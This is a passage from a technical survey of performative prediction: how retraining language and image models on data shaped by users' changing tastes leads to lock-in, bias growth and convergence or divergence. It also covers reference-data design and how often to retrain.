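The proof shows that the model and users' taste stabilize each other. Since the taste is close to φ(x), output x has a reward advantage of at least Δ/2, and selection lowers every other output's odds relative to x. The average output then stays close to x, which keeps users' taste close to φ(x), and the next round starts under the same conditions. A larger K makes ρ smaller and lock-in faster.

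The theorem covers only the last part of a takeover. For outputs with unrelated features, Δ is 1, so x must already have a share above 87.5%. The style that started at 51% was far below that. An item that users slightly prefer also won't always come to dominate, although Wei and colleagues write that it will. Suppose users slightly prefer style A to style B, with a reward 0.1 higher, but the model uses A only 1% of the time. With τ = 1, r = 0.1 and many options, A's share rises to about 1.1% in the first round. By then users have seen so much of B that they slightly prefer it, and B takes over.

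The loop locks in a set of features, which several texts may share. If two outputs have the same features, users like them equally and any mixture of the two can persist. A loop that selects only for tone could therefore settle on one tone and still produce varied content. The single-output equilibria remain even if users don't move a fixed fraction of the way each round, provided they stop changing once their taste matches what they see.

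### When reference data gives a single outcome

Reference data can remove this dependence on the starting point. To see when, compare two histories that use the same reference data but start from different models and tastes. Let d_t be the total variation distance between the two models and s_t the distance between the two tastes. Wei and colleagues show that

$$d_{t+1}\le u\,(L_p\,d_t+L_w\,s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\le(1-r)\,s_t+2r\,d_{t+1}$$

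L_p limits how far the distribution of picks moves when the model changes, and L_w limits how far it moves when users' taste changes. The 2 is there because moving output from one kind to its exact opposite changes the average features by up to twice the amount moved. The taste gap therefore can't stay above twice the model gap. Replacing s_t with 2d_t gives

$$d_{t+1}\le u\,(L_p+2L_w)\,d_t$$

If u(L_p + 2L_w) is below 1, the loop is a contraction, so it has a single equilibrium, which consists of one model and one taste. This condition doesn't depend on the adaptation rate r, but convergence is slow when tastes adapt slowly.

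The constants L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ} grow very quickly with τ. The table shows the resulting requirements, and its second column gives the chance that users pick an output that exactly matches their taste over an unrelated one.

| Sharpness τ | Chance of picking the favourite | Synthetic share u must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.003 |
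| 2.5 | 92% | 0.000004 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0000000001 |

At τ = 1, more than 99.7% of the training data would have to be reference data. At τ = 5, even one synthetic example in a billion would be too many. The condition is stricter than necessary in the first row, where the theorem requires u to be below one sixth. Random picks are a fair sample of the model's own output, so the loop converges for any u below 1, as in the last section.

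We can find a more realistic limit by solving for the equilibria of a particular case. Suppose there are ten unrelated categories, the reference data contains equal amounts of each, τ is 5 and users have many options. If one category has a share x and the other nine divide the rest equally, an equilibrium satisfies

$$x=\frac{1-u}{10}+u\,\frac{x\,e^{5x}}{x\,e^{5x}+(1-x)\,e^{5(1-x)/9}}$$

The balanced solution, x = 0.1, always exists. Solutions in which one category dominates exist only when u exceeds about 0.43. Between that value and u = 2/3, both kinds of solution are stable, so the outcome depends on where the loop starts. At u = 0.5, a category that users strongly liked at the start would keep about half of the output permanently, whichever category it was. In this case, 60% reference data prevents single-category lock-in and 50% doesn't. The theorem's limit is several billion times too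 low.

### What the experiments tested

Wei and colleagues ran the loop with simulated users. In the main experiment, an image model produced 10,000 pictures in each round, and they used the formula for users' choices to select 5,000. Acting as the developer, they then mixed these with CIFAR-10 photographs and fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on 5,000 pictures. The features came from a classifier, so a user's taste was mostly a preference for certain classes. They set τ = 5 and r = 0.01, and the number of options was in effect unlimited.

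| Model | Synthetic share u | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main image model | 1 | 20 | The class users initially preferred rose from about 10% to over 95% |
| Main image model | 0.5 | 20 | Airplanes, the preferred class, levelled off at around 50% |
| Main image model | 0.1 | 20 | Classes stayed close to equal, whether users first preferred airplanes or cats |
| Diffusion model | 1 | 10 | Airplanes reached 58–59% in three separate runs |
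| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 1 | 10 | Sports stories, the preferred topic, exceeded 90% |

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote news stories on the four topics of AG News, a collection of news articles. It also locked into science and technology when users initially preferred that topic. Lock-in occurred in both pictures and text, even though real training is much less exact than the theory. Airplanes should have gone from 10% to 94% in the first round according to the formula. They rose more slowly, probably because training was incomplete and the pool of candidates was small, since a model that draws only 1,000 airplanes can't supply 5,000 different ones.

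The runs at u = 0.1 are weaker evidence for the convergence theorem than they may appear. At τ = 5, a synthetic share of 0.1 is about a billion times the theorem's limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the stability seen in these runs. Some of that stability also comes from keeping 90% of each training set fixed and balanced, which means that a model that copies its data gives every class a share between 9% and 19%, whatever users prefer.

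Users' tastes also hardly moved. At r = 0.01, the initial taste still has 82% of its weight after 20 rounds and would take about 69 rounds to lose half. Runs of this length can't show whether users who start out preferring airplanes and users who start out preferring cats end up with the same taste, as the theorem requires. A test would need several hundred rounds or a larger r. Wei and colleagues tried r = 0.3, but only without reference data. Faster adaptation slowed the airplanes' takeover at first, because users' tastes moved towards output that was still varied, but airplanes eventually became more common anyway.

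Most settings had only one run. GPT-2's mix of topics fluctuated from round to round and was uneven even when it trained only on balanced reference data. The largest limitation is that the "users" were formulas. The experiments with biased writing assistants, which the paper cites as evidence that tastes shift, measured people's attitudes after one task, not how far tastes shift from one model to the next. Nobody has estimated τ or r for the users of a real chatbot.

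### Choosing reference data and paying for it

Reference data need not imitate the original human distribution. Wei and colleagues propose choosing it so that certain kinds of output never fall below a minimum share, at the lowest cost. If each training set has N examples and reference examples of kind i cost c_i each, a round costs

$$J=(1-u)\,N\sum_i c_i\,p_{\text{ref},i}$$

The difficulty is that the minimum applies to the equilibrium, which has no simple formula. Their solution is to assume the worst about users' picks. For separate categories, this means assuming that the picks contain nothing from the protected category. The reference data must then supply the whole minimum share θ, which requires

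$$p_{\text{ref},i}\ge\frac{\theta}{1-u}$$

For each value of u, finding the cheapest reference data is now a linear program, a standard optimization problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. The developer solves it for a range of values of u and keeps the cheapest solution. Wei and colleagues state the guarantee only for values of u that meet their convergence condition, but for separate categories it holds much more widely. If reference pictures of frogs make up 8% of every training set, a model that copies its training set produces at least 8% frogs in every round, whether or not the loop converges.

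In the CIFAR-10 test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks were each protected at 8%. Pictures in these classes cost 25 to 30 units each, compared with 1 unit in the cheapest classes.

| Reference data | u | Cost per round | Shares of the four protected classes at round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 0.5 | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 0.2 | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
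| Designed | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The designed data met the target. Using equal amounts of every class guarantees 8% only if u is at most 0.2, so the designed data cost a third less than equal amounts for the same guarantee. Almost all of the remaining cost is unavoidable under this method, because buying 8% of 5,000 pictures from each protected class costs 44,000 in total. Raising u from 0.2 to 0.67 saved only 5%, because it replaced cheap filler.

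The drawback of that saving is that the method protects only the classes someone has thought to list. At u = 0.67, the designed reference data consisted almost entirely of the four protected classes, with a few automobiles and no birds, cats, deer or dogs. In the idealised loop, users who prefer airplanes would then eventually eliminate birds, cats, deer and dogs. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that a platform could use the same tool to filter out content.

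The method worked less well for text because it guarantees a topic's share of the training data, and GPT-2 did not reproduce that share in its output. The goal was to keep world news at 15% of the output. GPT-2 had produced only 37.5% of the expected share in earlier runs, so the researchers raised the target in the calculation to 40%, but world news still made up only 14% of the output. This cost 26,250 per round. Using equal amounts of all four topics at the same u cost 19,688 and gave 12%.

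### When dissatisfied users leave

Feedback can also change the data without changing anyone's taste. If people the model serves badly stop using it, the remaining users supply a larger share of the data. This can shift the model's predictions, just as a change in the mix of letters and reports did in an earlier example.

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. In its general scheme, the model's performance on each group determines how many prompts that group supplies next. The model answers the prompts, and the developer trains the next model on those answers. But in the experiments, the disadvantaged group's share followed a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model performed for that group. In a news task, for example, the share fell from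 40% to 22% over three rounds. The experiments therefore show what happens if users leave, but they don't test whether poor performance is the cause.

In the news task, models continued American news articles, and right-leaning articles were the advantaged group. A classifier judged the continuations of 1,000 balanced test articles, so an unbiased model should score about 50% right-leaning. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The runs with human text used the same shrinking share of left-leaning articles. "Incremental" means that the developer fine-tuned the previous round's model, and "from the base model" means that the developer started again from the base model each round.

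| | Start | After three rounds on human text | After three rounds on generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, incremental | 55.9% | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Right-leaning, from the base model | 55.9% | 60.9% | 64.9% |
| Text quality (0 to 3), incremental | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.25 |
| Text quality (0 to 3), from the base model | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.34 |

Generated text made the bias grow faster, especially when each model built on the previous one. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who watched only such tests could miss the growing bias.

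Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback speeds up this growth, but their comparison with an older Llama model makes the cause uncertain. With the same prompts every round and no change in the groups, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 70.6%. With fresh prompts, it reached 74.0% when the disadvantaged group shrank and 74.6% when the groups stayed constant. Most of the rise therefore happened without anyone leaving, and the rest may have come from the fresh prompts. Differences of a point or two are within the sampling error for 1,000 articles.

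They call this lean towards one group preference bias, and distinguish it from disparate bias, which is a gap in the model's performance between groups. Disparate bias shrank over the rounds. In a mathematics task, the gap in accuracy between easy school problems and hard olympiad problems narrowed, but overall accuracy fell too. A narrower gap is not in itself a gain in fairness, because it can appear simply when a model gets worse at problems it used to solve.

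One remedy they tested was keeping all earlier data, including the original human text. In a task that measured models' preference for factual over creative writing, this brought bias close to that of models trained on human data. In the news task, keeping the data only slowed the increase in bias, and it didn't reduce one model's bias when the developer trained that model incrementally.

Their remedy combines selection with reweighting. The model writes at least four answers to each prompt, and a scoring rule favours fluent answers that resemble the original human continuation. The developer then takes more answers from the disadvantaged group. Under their formula, a group that supplied 22% of the prompts would supply 58.5% of the training data. Of the methods they compared, this worked best on the news task and second best, after keeping old data, on the writing task. But scoring resemblance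 requires a human continuation for every prompt, so the remedy depends on reference data even though the training set is synthetic.

Two smaller experiments suggest that the training method and the source of the data also matter. In one, the developer used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and ranked the answers only by text quality. Over three rounds, the right-leaning share fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.3%, and quality improved. In the other, part of the training data came from a different language model. When the model's own output made up 20% of the data, the right-leaning share rose from 60.5% to 69.9% in the first round and then fell to 67.4%. Wang and colleagues describe the share as no longer increasing, which is accurate only after the first round. The other model's text counts as reference data, but training mostly on it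 still left the model more biased than at the start.

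## How often to retrain relative to how fast people change

In the last section, users' taste moved a fraction r of the way towards the model's output in each round, so it depended on earlier models as well as the current one. The theorem for ordinary retraining leaves this out because it assumes that people finish responding before the developer collects the next dataset. If people respond slowly, the developer has to choose how long to wait before retraining, and in some loops that choice determines whether the models converge.

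### A population with memory

Suppose people in the running example move a tenth of the remaining distance toward a + b·m in each time step, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. If the deployed model is at 2, they move toward 2. People whose average is 0 will be at 0.2 one step later, and people whose average is 4 will be at 3.8. The model is the same in both cases but the data differ, so a distribution map D(θ), which depends only on the model, can't describe the data.

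Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, use a transition map instead. It takes the population's current distribution as well as the deployed model:

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$$

In the running example, if h is people's average, the transition map is

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+r\,(a+b\,m_t-h_t)$$

Earlier models can affect the future only through the current distribution. If the developer keeps one model in place and the map shrinks the differences between populations, people eventually settle at a distribution that depends only on that model. D(θ) then describes this final distribution, which may be far from what the developer sees in the next dataset. Brown and colleagues define a stable pair as a model and a distribution where the model is the best fit for the distribution, and the distribution stays the same while the model is in use.

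Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this setup is a Markov decision process, the standard formal model of reinforcement learning. The state is the population's distribution, and the action is the choice of model. They add that specialised methods can be more efficient than general reinforcement learning, because the developer sees samples from the current distribution at every step as well as a score for the deployed model.

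### Retraining every round or waiting

The convergence results of Brown and colleagues rest on a condition called joint sensitivity. A transition map is ε-jointly sensitive if, for all distributions d and d′ and all models θ and θ′,

$$W_1(\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta),\mathrm{Tr}(d';\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,W_1(d,d')+\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

The condition limits both how much of an old difference between populations survives one round and how far people move in that round when the model changes. If the loss is β-jointly smooth and γ-strongly convex, retraining every round converges to a single stable pair whenever

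$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)<1$$

When β = γ, ε must be below one half, whereas the memoryless theorem allows anything below 1.

The stricter limit is necessary if ε is all the developer knows. In a counterexample by Brown and colleagues, the loss is squared error and people's next value is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is their present value. At ε = 0.6, each change in the model is 1.2 times as large as the one before. This is the running example with r = 0.4 and b = 1.5. When the model moves by one unit, people move by 0.6 in the first round but eventually by 1.5, because each round's response carries over into the next. A developer who measured only the first round would think the feedback was weak, even though the model would keep drifting by larger and larger amounts.

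The condition also fails for many loops that converge. At r = 0.1 and b = 0.5, nine tenths of an old difference remains after each step, and a unit change in the model moves people by only 0.05 in the next step. Joint sensitivity uses one constant for both effects, so ε has to be 0.9, and the left side of the condition is 1.8. Yet retraining every step reduces the error by 5% each time. When β = γ, the theorem covers only people who complete more than half of their response within one round. Using a separate constant for each effect would fix this, because the same proof would then give a contraction factor of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, which is exact here.

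Instead of retraining every round, a developer can use what Brown and colleagues call Delayed RRM (repeated risk minimization), which keeps each model in place until people have nearly settled before fitting the next one. This brings the loop close to the memoryless setting. Their proof requires ε/(1 − ε) to be below γ/(2β), or ε below one third when β = γ. The ratio ε/(1 − ε) equals the sum ε + ε² + ε³ + …, which is an upper bound on people's total response after all the carry-over. The factor of 2 allows for people not having settled completely. Without it, the condition would be the same as for retraining every round.

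Waiting between retrainings is slower in the worst-case bounds. To come within a distance δ of the stable model, ordinary retraining needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/δ). Delayed RRM needs a number proportional to (log(1/δ))², because a smaller δ requires both more retrainings and a longer wait before each one. Doubling the number of correct digits therefore takes about twice as many rounds with ordinary retraining and four times as many with Delayed RRM.

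Memory also weakens the guarantee on how good a stable model is. Brown and colleagues judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss once people have finished adapting to it. The distance between a stable model and one with the lowest long-run loss is at most 2L_zε/(γ(1 − ε)), where L_z again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Without memory, the bound is 2L_zε/γ, which is 10 times smaller at ε = 0.9.

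Their simulation gave each of three groups a copy of the credit-scoring data. One group responded to the current model, another to the previous model and the last to the model before that. They compared retraining every round with retraining every third round, by which time all the groups had caught up. Waiting took fewer retrainings to converge at the two lower strengths of response they tried, but retraining every round took fewer rounds at every strength. The choice therefore depends on whether it is more important to limit the number of retrainings or the number of rounds.

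At those two strengths, accuracy also became high long before the models stopped changing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy might conclude that a loop had settled while its models were still changing. The two procedures differed little in accuracy at these strengths. At the greatest strength, accuracy rose much more slowly as the wait grew longer.

For this kind of delayed response, Brown and colleagues prove that both procedures converge under the memoryless condition, ε below γ/β. Above that threshold, their results can differ. With three such groups in the running example, retraining every round makes each new model equal to a plus b times the average of the last three models. This converges for any b between −3 and 1, for the same reason that training on old datasets helped in an earlier section. Waiting for all three groups to respond before retraining gives a + b·m, which converges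 only for b between −1 and 1. If b = −1.5, the models therefore diverge when the developer waits but converge when it retrains every round.

### How cadence changes the running example

Now suppose everyone moves gradually at the same rate r, and the developer refits the model every k steps. When the developer deploys a model m, it equals people's average, because the developer has just fitted it to them. Each step then multiplies their distance from a + b·m by 1 − r. After k steps they have covered a share

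$$s=1-(1-r)^k$$

of the distance from m to a + b·m, and the next model is

$$m'=m+s\,(a+b\,m-m)$$

Subtracting the fixed point m* = a/(1 − b) from both sides gives

$$m'-m^*=\big[1-s(1-b)\big]\,(m-m^*)$$

This is the earlier formula for one gradient step, with s in place of the step size η. People who change slowly therefore have the same effect on the loop as training with small gradient steps. The model copies their average completely, but their average hasn't moved far.

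For r = 0.1, the table shows the absolute value of the factor that multiplies the error at each time step. The loop converges when this value is below 1.

| Steps between retrainings k | Share of response completed s | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 | b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.950 | 1.050 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.954 | 1.040 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.961 | 1.029 | 0.995 |
| 11 | 69% | 0.963 | 1.027 | 1.005 |
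| 50 | 99% | 0.986 | 1.008 | 1.014 |

At b = 0.5, the loop converges however often the developer retrains, but it converges sooner with frequent retraining. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 90 steps if the developer retrains every step and 120 if they retrain every ten. While a model stays in place, people approach a value short of the fixed point, and each retraining moves that value closer to it. But retraining every step uses 90 retrainings, while retraining every ten steps uses only 12, the same trade-off as in the simulation.

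When b = 1.5, the loop diverges at every retraining cadence. Each retraining moves people's target farther from the fixed point, so retraining less often slows the drift. The error doubles in about 14 steps at k = 1 and in about 25 at k = 10. If the developer stopped retraining, the drift would stop and people would settle at a + b·m, but the model would stay wrong by half its distance from the fixed point.

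At b = −2, whether retraining converges depends on how often the developer retrains. With a = 1, the fixed point is 1/3. If the model and people both start at 0, retraining every four steps gives 0.344 the first time, which is already close to the fixed point. Retraining every ten steps gives 0.65, 0.03 and 0.62 the first three times, and takes 98 retrainings to cut the error a hundredfold. Retraining every eleven steps gives 0.69, −0.04 and 0.73, and the swings keep growing. People eventually move twice as far as the model did, in the opposite direction, so retraining works best when they are about a third of the way through their reaction.

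In general, the error shrinks if s(1 − b) lies between 0 and 2. The loop therefore converges at every cadence when b is between −1 and 1, and at none when b is 1 or more. When b is below −1, it converges only if s is less than 2/(1 − b). So the cadence affects whether the loop converges only when people move in the opposite direction from the model, and further than it moved. When people follow the model, the cadence affects only how quickly the error changes.

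These results assume that people respond linearly, all at the same constant rate, and that the independent component stays fixed. Writers who adapt at different rates can behave differently. The results also assume that the developer trains only on the latest data and deploys each new model immediately. Immediate deployment is unrealistic for language models because training and testing take time, and a delay can have the same effect as infrequent retraining, even when releases are frequent. Suppose b = −2 and the developer retrains every step, but each model fits the opinions people held some steps earlier. The loop converges if the data are up to 10 steps old and diverges if they are 11 or more steps old.

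### Collecting more data before deploying

A developer may also wait to collect more data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, isolates this reason by assuming that people respond immediately. It proves that greedy deployment (a release after every gradient step) and lazy deployment (many steps between releases) both converge if ε is below γ/β and the variance of the gradients is limited.

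In the lazy version, the developer collects about n₀·j^α data points before deployment number j, where α sets how fast the batches grow. The table shows how much the guaranteed requirements grow when the developer wants a squared error a hundred times smaller. It leaves out a small correction that disappears as the first batch grows.

| Procedure | Deployments multiply by | Data points multiply by |
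|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 100 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 3.2 | 316 |

Fast-growing batches greatly reduce the number of deployments but require more data than greedy deployment. They suit a developer who has plenty of data and for whom each release is expensive. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that releases can also burden users, who have to adapt to each new model. The table shows how the requirements grow, but not how large they are at the start. In simulations, slow-growing batches made faster progress early on, but fast-growing ones did better in the long run.

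On the credit-scoring data, where the threshold γ/β was about 0.01, greedy deployment again did better when the response was weak (ε = 0.001), and lazy deployment did better when it was strong (ε = 100). The advantage of lazy deployment grew as α increased. A bad first model also matters less under lazy deployment, because its effect shrinks geometrically with the number of deployments, whereas under greedy deployment it shrinks only in inverse proportion to that number.

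If people respond slowly, a large batch mixes different stages of their response. Suppose r = 0.1 and the developer collects data evenly over ten steps after a release. People have completed 65% of their response by the last step, but the batch reflects only 41% of it on average. The most recent data alone would reflect more of the response but provide fewer examples to learn from.

### Learning while people are still moving

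A developer can also retrain continually in small steps while people adapt. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, analyse greedy deployment when each new data point depends on the previous one as well as on the current model. For example, a loan applicant may need months to build a credit history that suits the bank's latest rule. The data are then biased towards people's responses to earlier models, so the developer has no unbiased sample of their final response to the current one.

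Li and Wai show that this bias doesn't prevent convergence. If ε is below γ/β and the step sizes shrink suitably, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, the same rate as when people respond immediately. As the steps shrink, the model changes so little that people nearly catch up with it. When people respond more slowly, the steps must be smaller and the error bound is larger by a constant factor.

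The proof assumes that people settle fairly quickly if the model stops changing, and that their behaviour from one step to the next changes smoothly with the model. It also assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's weights, which isn't true for language models. Without strong convexity, Li and Wai prove only that the procedure reaches a region where the gradient of the performative risk is small. The size of that region depends on how strongly the data respond to the model, and the models in it aren't guaranteed to be good.

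In Li and Wai's credit-scoring experiment, five applicants at a time adjusted their features by a small step. With smaller steps, training still converged, but slightly more slowly. When the learner made more updates between adjustments, the error fell more per adjustment. This agrees with the running example at b = 0.5, where frequent retraining saved time but required more retrainings.

A developer can't use the no-regret guarantee in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* to choose how often to retrain, because the guarantee takes the data that arose as given, and a different retraining schedule would have produced different data. The paper also leaves open whether lazy gradient descent has a similar guarantee.

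A developer who wants the optimal model needs to know how people respond to a model in the long run. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates this response from short-run changes, without waiting for it. Its method, Stateful PerfGD (performative gradient descent), records how the data changed after recent deployments, then separates the immediate effect of the model from the influence of the population's previous state.

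The running example shows how this works. At r = 0.1 and b = 0.5, raising the model by one unit moves people by 0.05 in the next step, and 90% of any earlier movement carries over. The total effect is

$$0.05\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{0.05}{1-0.9}=0.5$$

so the developer recovers b without waiting for people to settle. With many parameters, matrices replace the two numbers, but the formula has the same form.

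When people change slowly, small measurement errors can greatly change the estimate. If the developer measured a carry-over of 0.9 as 0.95, the estimated long-run effect would be 1 instead of 0.5, and a loop that converges would appear to be at the edge of runaway drift. Outside trends would also distort the estimate, just as they distorted the estimates of b from successive models. The more slowly people respond, the smaller the change at each step, and the more accurately the developer has to separate it from other changes.

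Izzo and colleagues assume that the data follow a known family of distributions with unknown parameters, and that people's memory of earlier states fades. They prove that at some point within T deployments, the squared gradient of the long-run risk is at most on the order of T^(−1/5), ignoring logarithmic factors and estimation error. Halving this bound takes 32 times as many deployments.

The method did much better than that in simulations. In one, people needed 64 deployments to complete 99% of their response, so r was about 0.07. Stateful PerfGD came close to the optimum after 50 deployments, while methods that had to wait fell well short of it. In a simulation of spammers who gradually adapted to a filter, Stateful PerfGD found the optimal filter in six deployments. Ordinary gradient retraining settled at a stable filter with a loss about 10% higher.

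These simulations had few parameters. With d model parameters and as many data parameters, the method needs a record of at least 2d deployments, which is impossible when d is the number of weights in a large language model. People often respond to a simple summary of a model, such as a credit score, so Izzo and colleagues suggest estimating only their response to that summary. For a chatbot, the summary might be its position on a few issues or how often it uses certain phrases. The developer would have to know in advance which features people respond to.

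*Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) also aims for the optimal model, but waits between updates. It assumes that the population's distribution moves a fraction r of the way to D(θ) each step, which could mean that a fraction r of people become aware of the current model. The developer keeps a model in place for several steps, called an epoch, then updates it using a gradient that includes the model's effect on the data. Convergence requires mixture dominance and ε below γ/(2β), which together make the performative risk strongly convex.

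If the developer knows how the model shifts the data, halving the permitted squared error takes about twice as many steps, apart from logarithmic factors. If the developer sees only the loss, halving it takes about four times as many steps, and the total also grows with the square of the number of parameters. In the theory, each epoch is long enough that the unfinished part of people's response is small compared with the other errors. That part shrinks geometrically, so the required epoch length grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision.

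### Comparing the two time scales

Ray and colleagues also estimated r from real data. SFpark, a pilot project in San Francisco, changed the price of street parking about every eight weeks to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. For one block near Fisherman's Wharf, they estimated that 95.9% of the gap between drivers' current behaviour and their final response to a price was still there a week later, so r is about 0.04 per week. At that rate, drivers complete half of their response in about 17 weeks and 90% in 55 weeks. They would have completed only 28% of it when SFpark changed the price again after eight weeks.

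Waiting for drivers' behavior to settle would therefore have meant changing the price about once a year. In simulations based on these estimates, changing it every eight weeks still brought the price close to the optimum. When the algorithm had only the loss as feedback, more frequent changes worked better because it needed many trials to average out random variation. The best interval also differed from block to block.

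The estimates are rough. Ray and colleagues fitted a line to prices and occupancies at the start and end of the pilot, so its slope also reflects anything else that affected parking over that period. On one block, the line implied that higher prices attracted more cars, which probably reflects some other cause.

For a chatbot, the comparable quantities are the interval between releases and the half-life of people's response, which is the time they take to complete half of it. In the simple model, people lose an old influence at the same rate as they take on a new one, so half of an opinion shift fades within one half-life after the influence ends. The table shows how much of their response people complete between releases, for some illustrative values.

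| Half-life of people's response | Release every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 88% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 years | 8% | 16% | 29% |

Even quarterly releases come close to the memoryless theory when the half-life is one month, but none of these schedules does when it is two years. If b = −2, the loop converges only when releases are less than about 1.6 half-lives apart. With quarterly releases, the loop would then diverge for a half-life of one month and converge for a half-life of six months.

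We can't tell from the experiments with biased writing assistants which row applies, because they measured people's attitudes after a single task. One later survey of the same people would help but wouldn't be enough. Suppose an opinion has shifted by 10 points just after a conversation with a chatbot, and by 4 points a month later. The shift could be fading steadily with a half-life of 23 days, which would leave about 0.6 points after three months. Or 6 points could be temporary and 4 permanent, in which case the loop would have a long memory even though most of the shift disappeared quickly. A third survey could distinguish the two cases.

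How long the effect of one conversation lasts is also different from how people adapt to regular use. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day is influenced in the same way again before the earlier effect has faded, but may also grow used to the influence and respond less. The two-group experiment described earlier could measure both if it ran for several months, with repeated surveys that continued after the groups returned to the same model.

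The release interval is also only a rough guide to the cadence. Some people keep using an older model after a new one comes out, and a developer may have collected much of a new model's data long before its release. The three channels back into the training data also work at different speeds. Clicks can reflect a new model within days, whereas a web crawl includes pages from many earlier years. Old text in the training set slows convergence, just as people who change slowly would. Suppose people respond immediately with b = 0.5, but new text makes up only a fifth of the training set and the current model already matches the rest. The error then shrinks by 10% per retraining instead of 50%.

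The half-life matters most when a developer interprets an experiment. If two groups use models one unit apart for a single release interval, their average opinions end up s·b apart, not b. Suppose the interval is three months and the measured difference is 0.3. With a half-life of one month, b is about 0.34, and retraining converges quickly. With a half-life of six months, the same measurement means b is about 1.02, and retraining slowly drifts away from its fixed point.

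## Many people sharing one model: convergence, uniformity and false consensus

The running example tracks only people's average opinion. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the model settles at 2 whether everyone ends up with the opinion 2 or half the population ends up at 0 and the other half at 4. The convergence theorem holds in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether people agree or are divided.

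"Convergence" can mean that the retraining loop settles, that people become more alike, or that they agree on something false. The loop settles when retraining stops changing the model. People can become more alike even if the loop never settles, because runaway drift can carry everyone in the same direction. They can also become more alike by agreeing on something true, as when a chatbot teaches everyone the correct spelling of a word.

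### Writers who share a model

Thejaswi and colleagues study settling and uniformity in writing style. They describe a style as a set of probabilities over linguistic features, such as particular words or sentence structures. Writer i has a preferred style s_i, which never changes, and gives the model's style q a weight c_i between 0 and 1. In each time step, the writer moves a fraction r_i of the way towards the mixture

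$$(1-c_i)\,s_i+c_i\,q$$

If the model is fixed, every writer settles at this mixture. Writers who give the model full weight all end up with its style, and the others keep part of their own.

If the developer retrains the model, each new version keeps a share u of the old style and takes the rest from an average of the writers, in which writer i has weight w_i. At equilibrium, the model's style equals that average:

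$$q^*=\sum_i w_i\,[(1-c_i)s_i+c_i q^*]\quad\text{so}\quad q^*=\frac{\sum_i w_i(1-c_i)s_i}{1-\sum_i w_i c_i}$$

This is the familiar fixed point a/(1 − b). The numerator is the independent component a, and the feedback coefficient b is the average weight that writers give the model. If every writer gives some weight to their own preference, b is below 1, so the loop converges.

Suppose two groups are of equal size. Without a model's influence, the first would use some phrase 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The table compares two ways they might respond to a shared, retrained model.

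| | Both groups give the model weight 0.5 | First group gives it 0.9, second gives it 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent component a | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Feedback coefficient b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model settles at | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| First group settles at | 0.35 | 0.686 |
| Second group settles at | 0.65 | 0.794 |

The feedback coefficient is the same in both columns, but the outcomes differ. When the groups conform equally, the model settles halfway between their preferences and half the original gap remains. When they conform unequally, the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.108, and the first group does almost all of the moving.

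The group that conforms less therefore largely determines the norm. Each group's influence on the model is proportional to w_i(1 − c_i), because the rest of its writing only repeats the model's style. The second group has half of the writers but 90% of the influence. A tenth of the population would have ten times the influence of everyone else combined if it gave the model a weight of 0.1 and the others gave it 0.99. If all writers gave the model full weight, a would be 0 and b would be 1, so any shared style could persist and the outcome would depend on the loop's starting point.

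Thejaswi and colleagues also bound how long this takes. To bring every style within ε of its limit, it is enough to wait

$$\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{(1-u)\,\min_i r_i(1-c_i)}$$

time steps. For a fixed model, ln(2/ε) divided by the slowest writer's adaptation rate is enough. Suppose the groups conform unequally, with r = 0.1, u = 0.25 and ε = 0.01. The bound is then 53 steps for a fixed model and 706 for a retrained one. The second figure is much too cautious, because the slowest part of the error actually shrinks by about 5% per step, so roughly 105 steps are enough.

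Retraining changes the norm that people move toward, but it doesn't necessarily make them more alike than a fixed model would. If all writers give the model the same weight c, the final gap between any two of them is 1 − c times the gap between their preferences, regardless of the model's position. With c = 0.5, a fixed model at 0.9 would leave the two groups at 0.55 and 0.85, the same distance apart as in the first column of the table.

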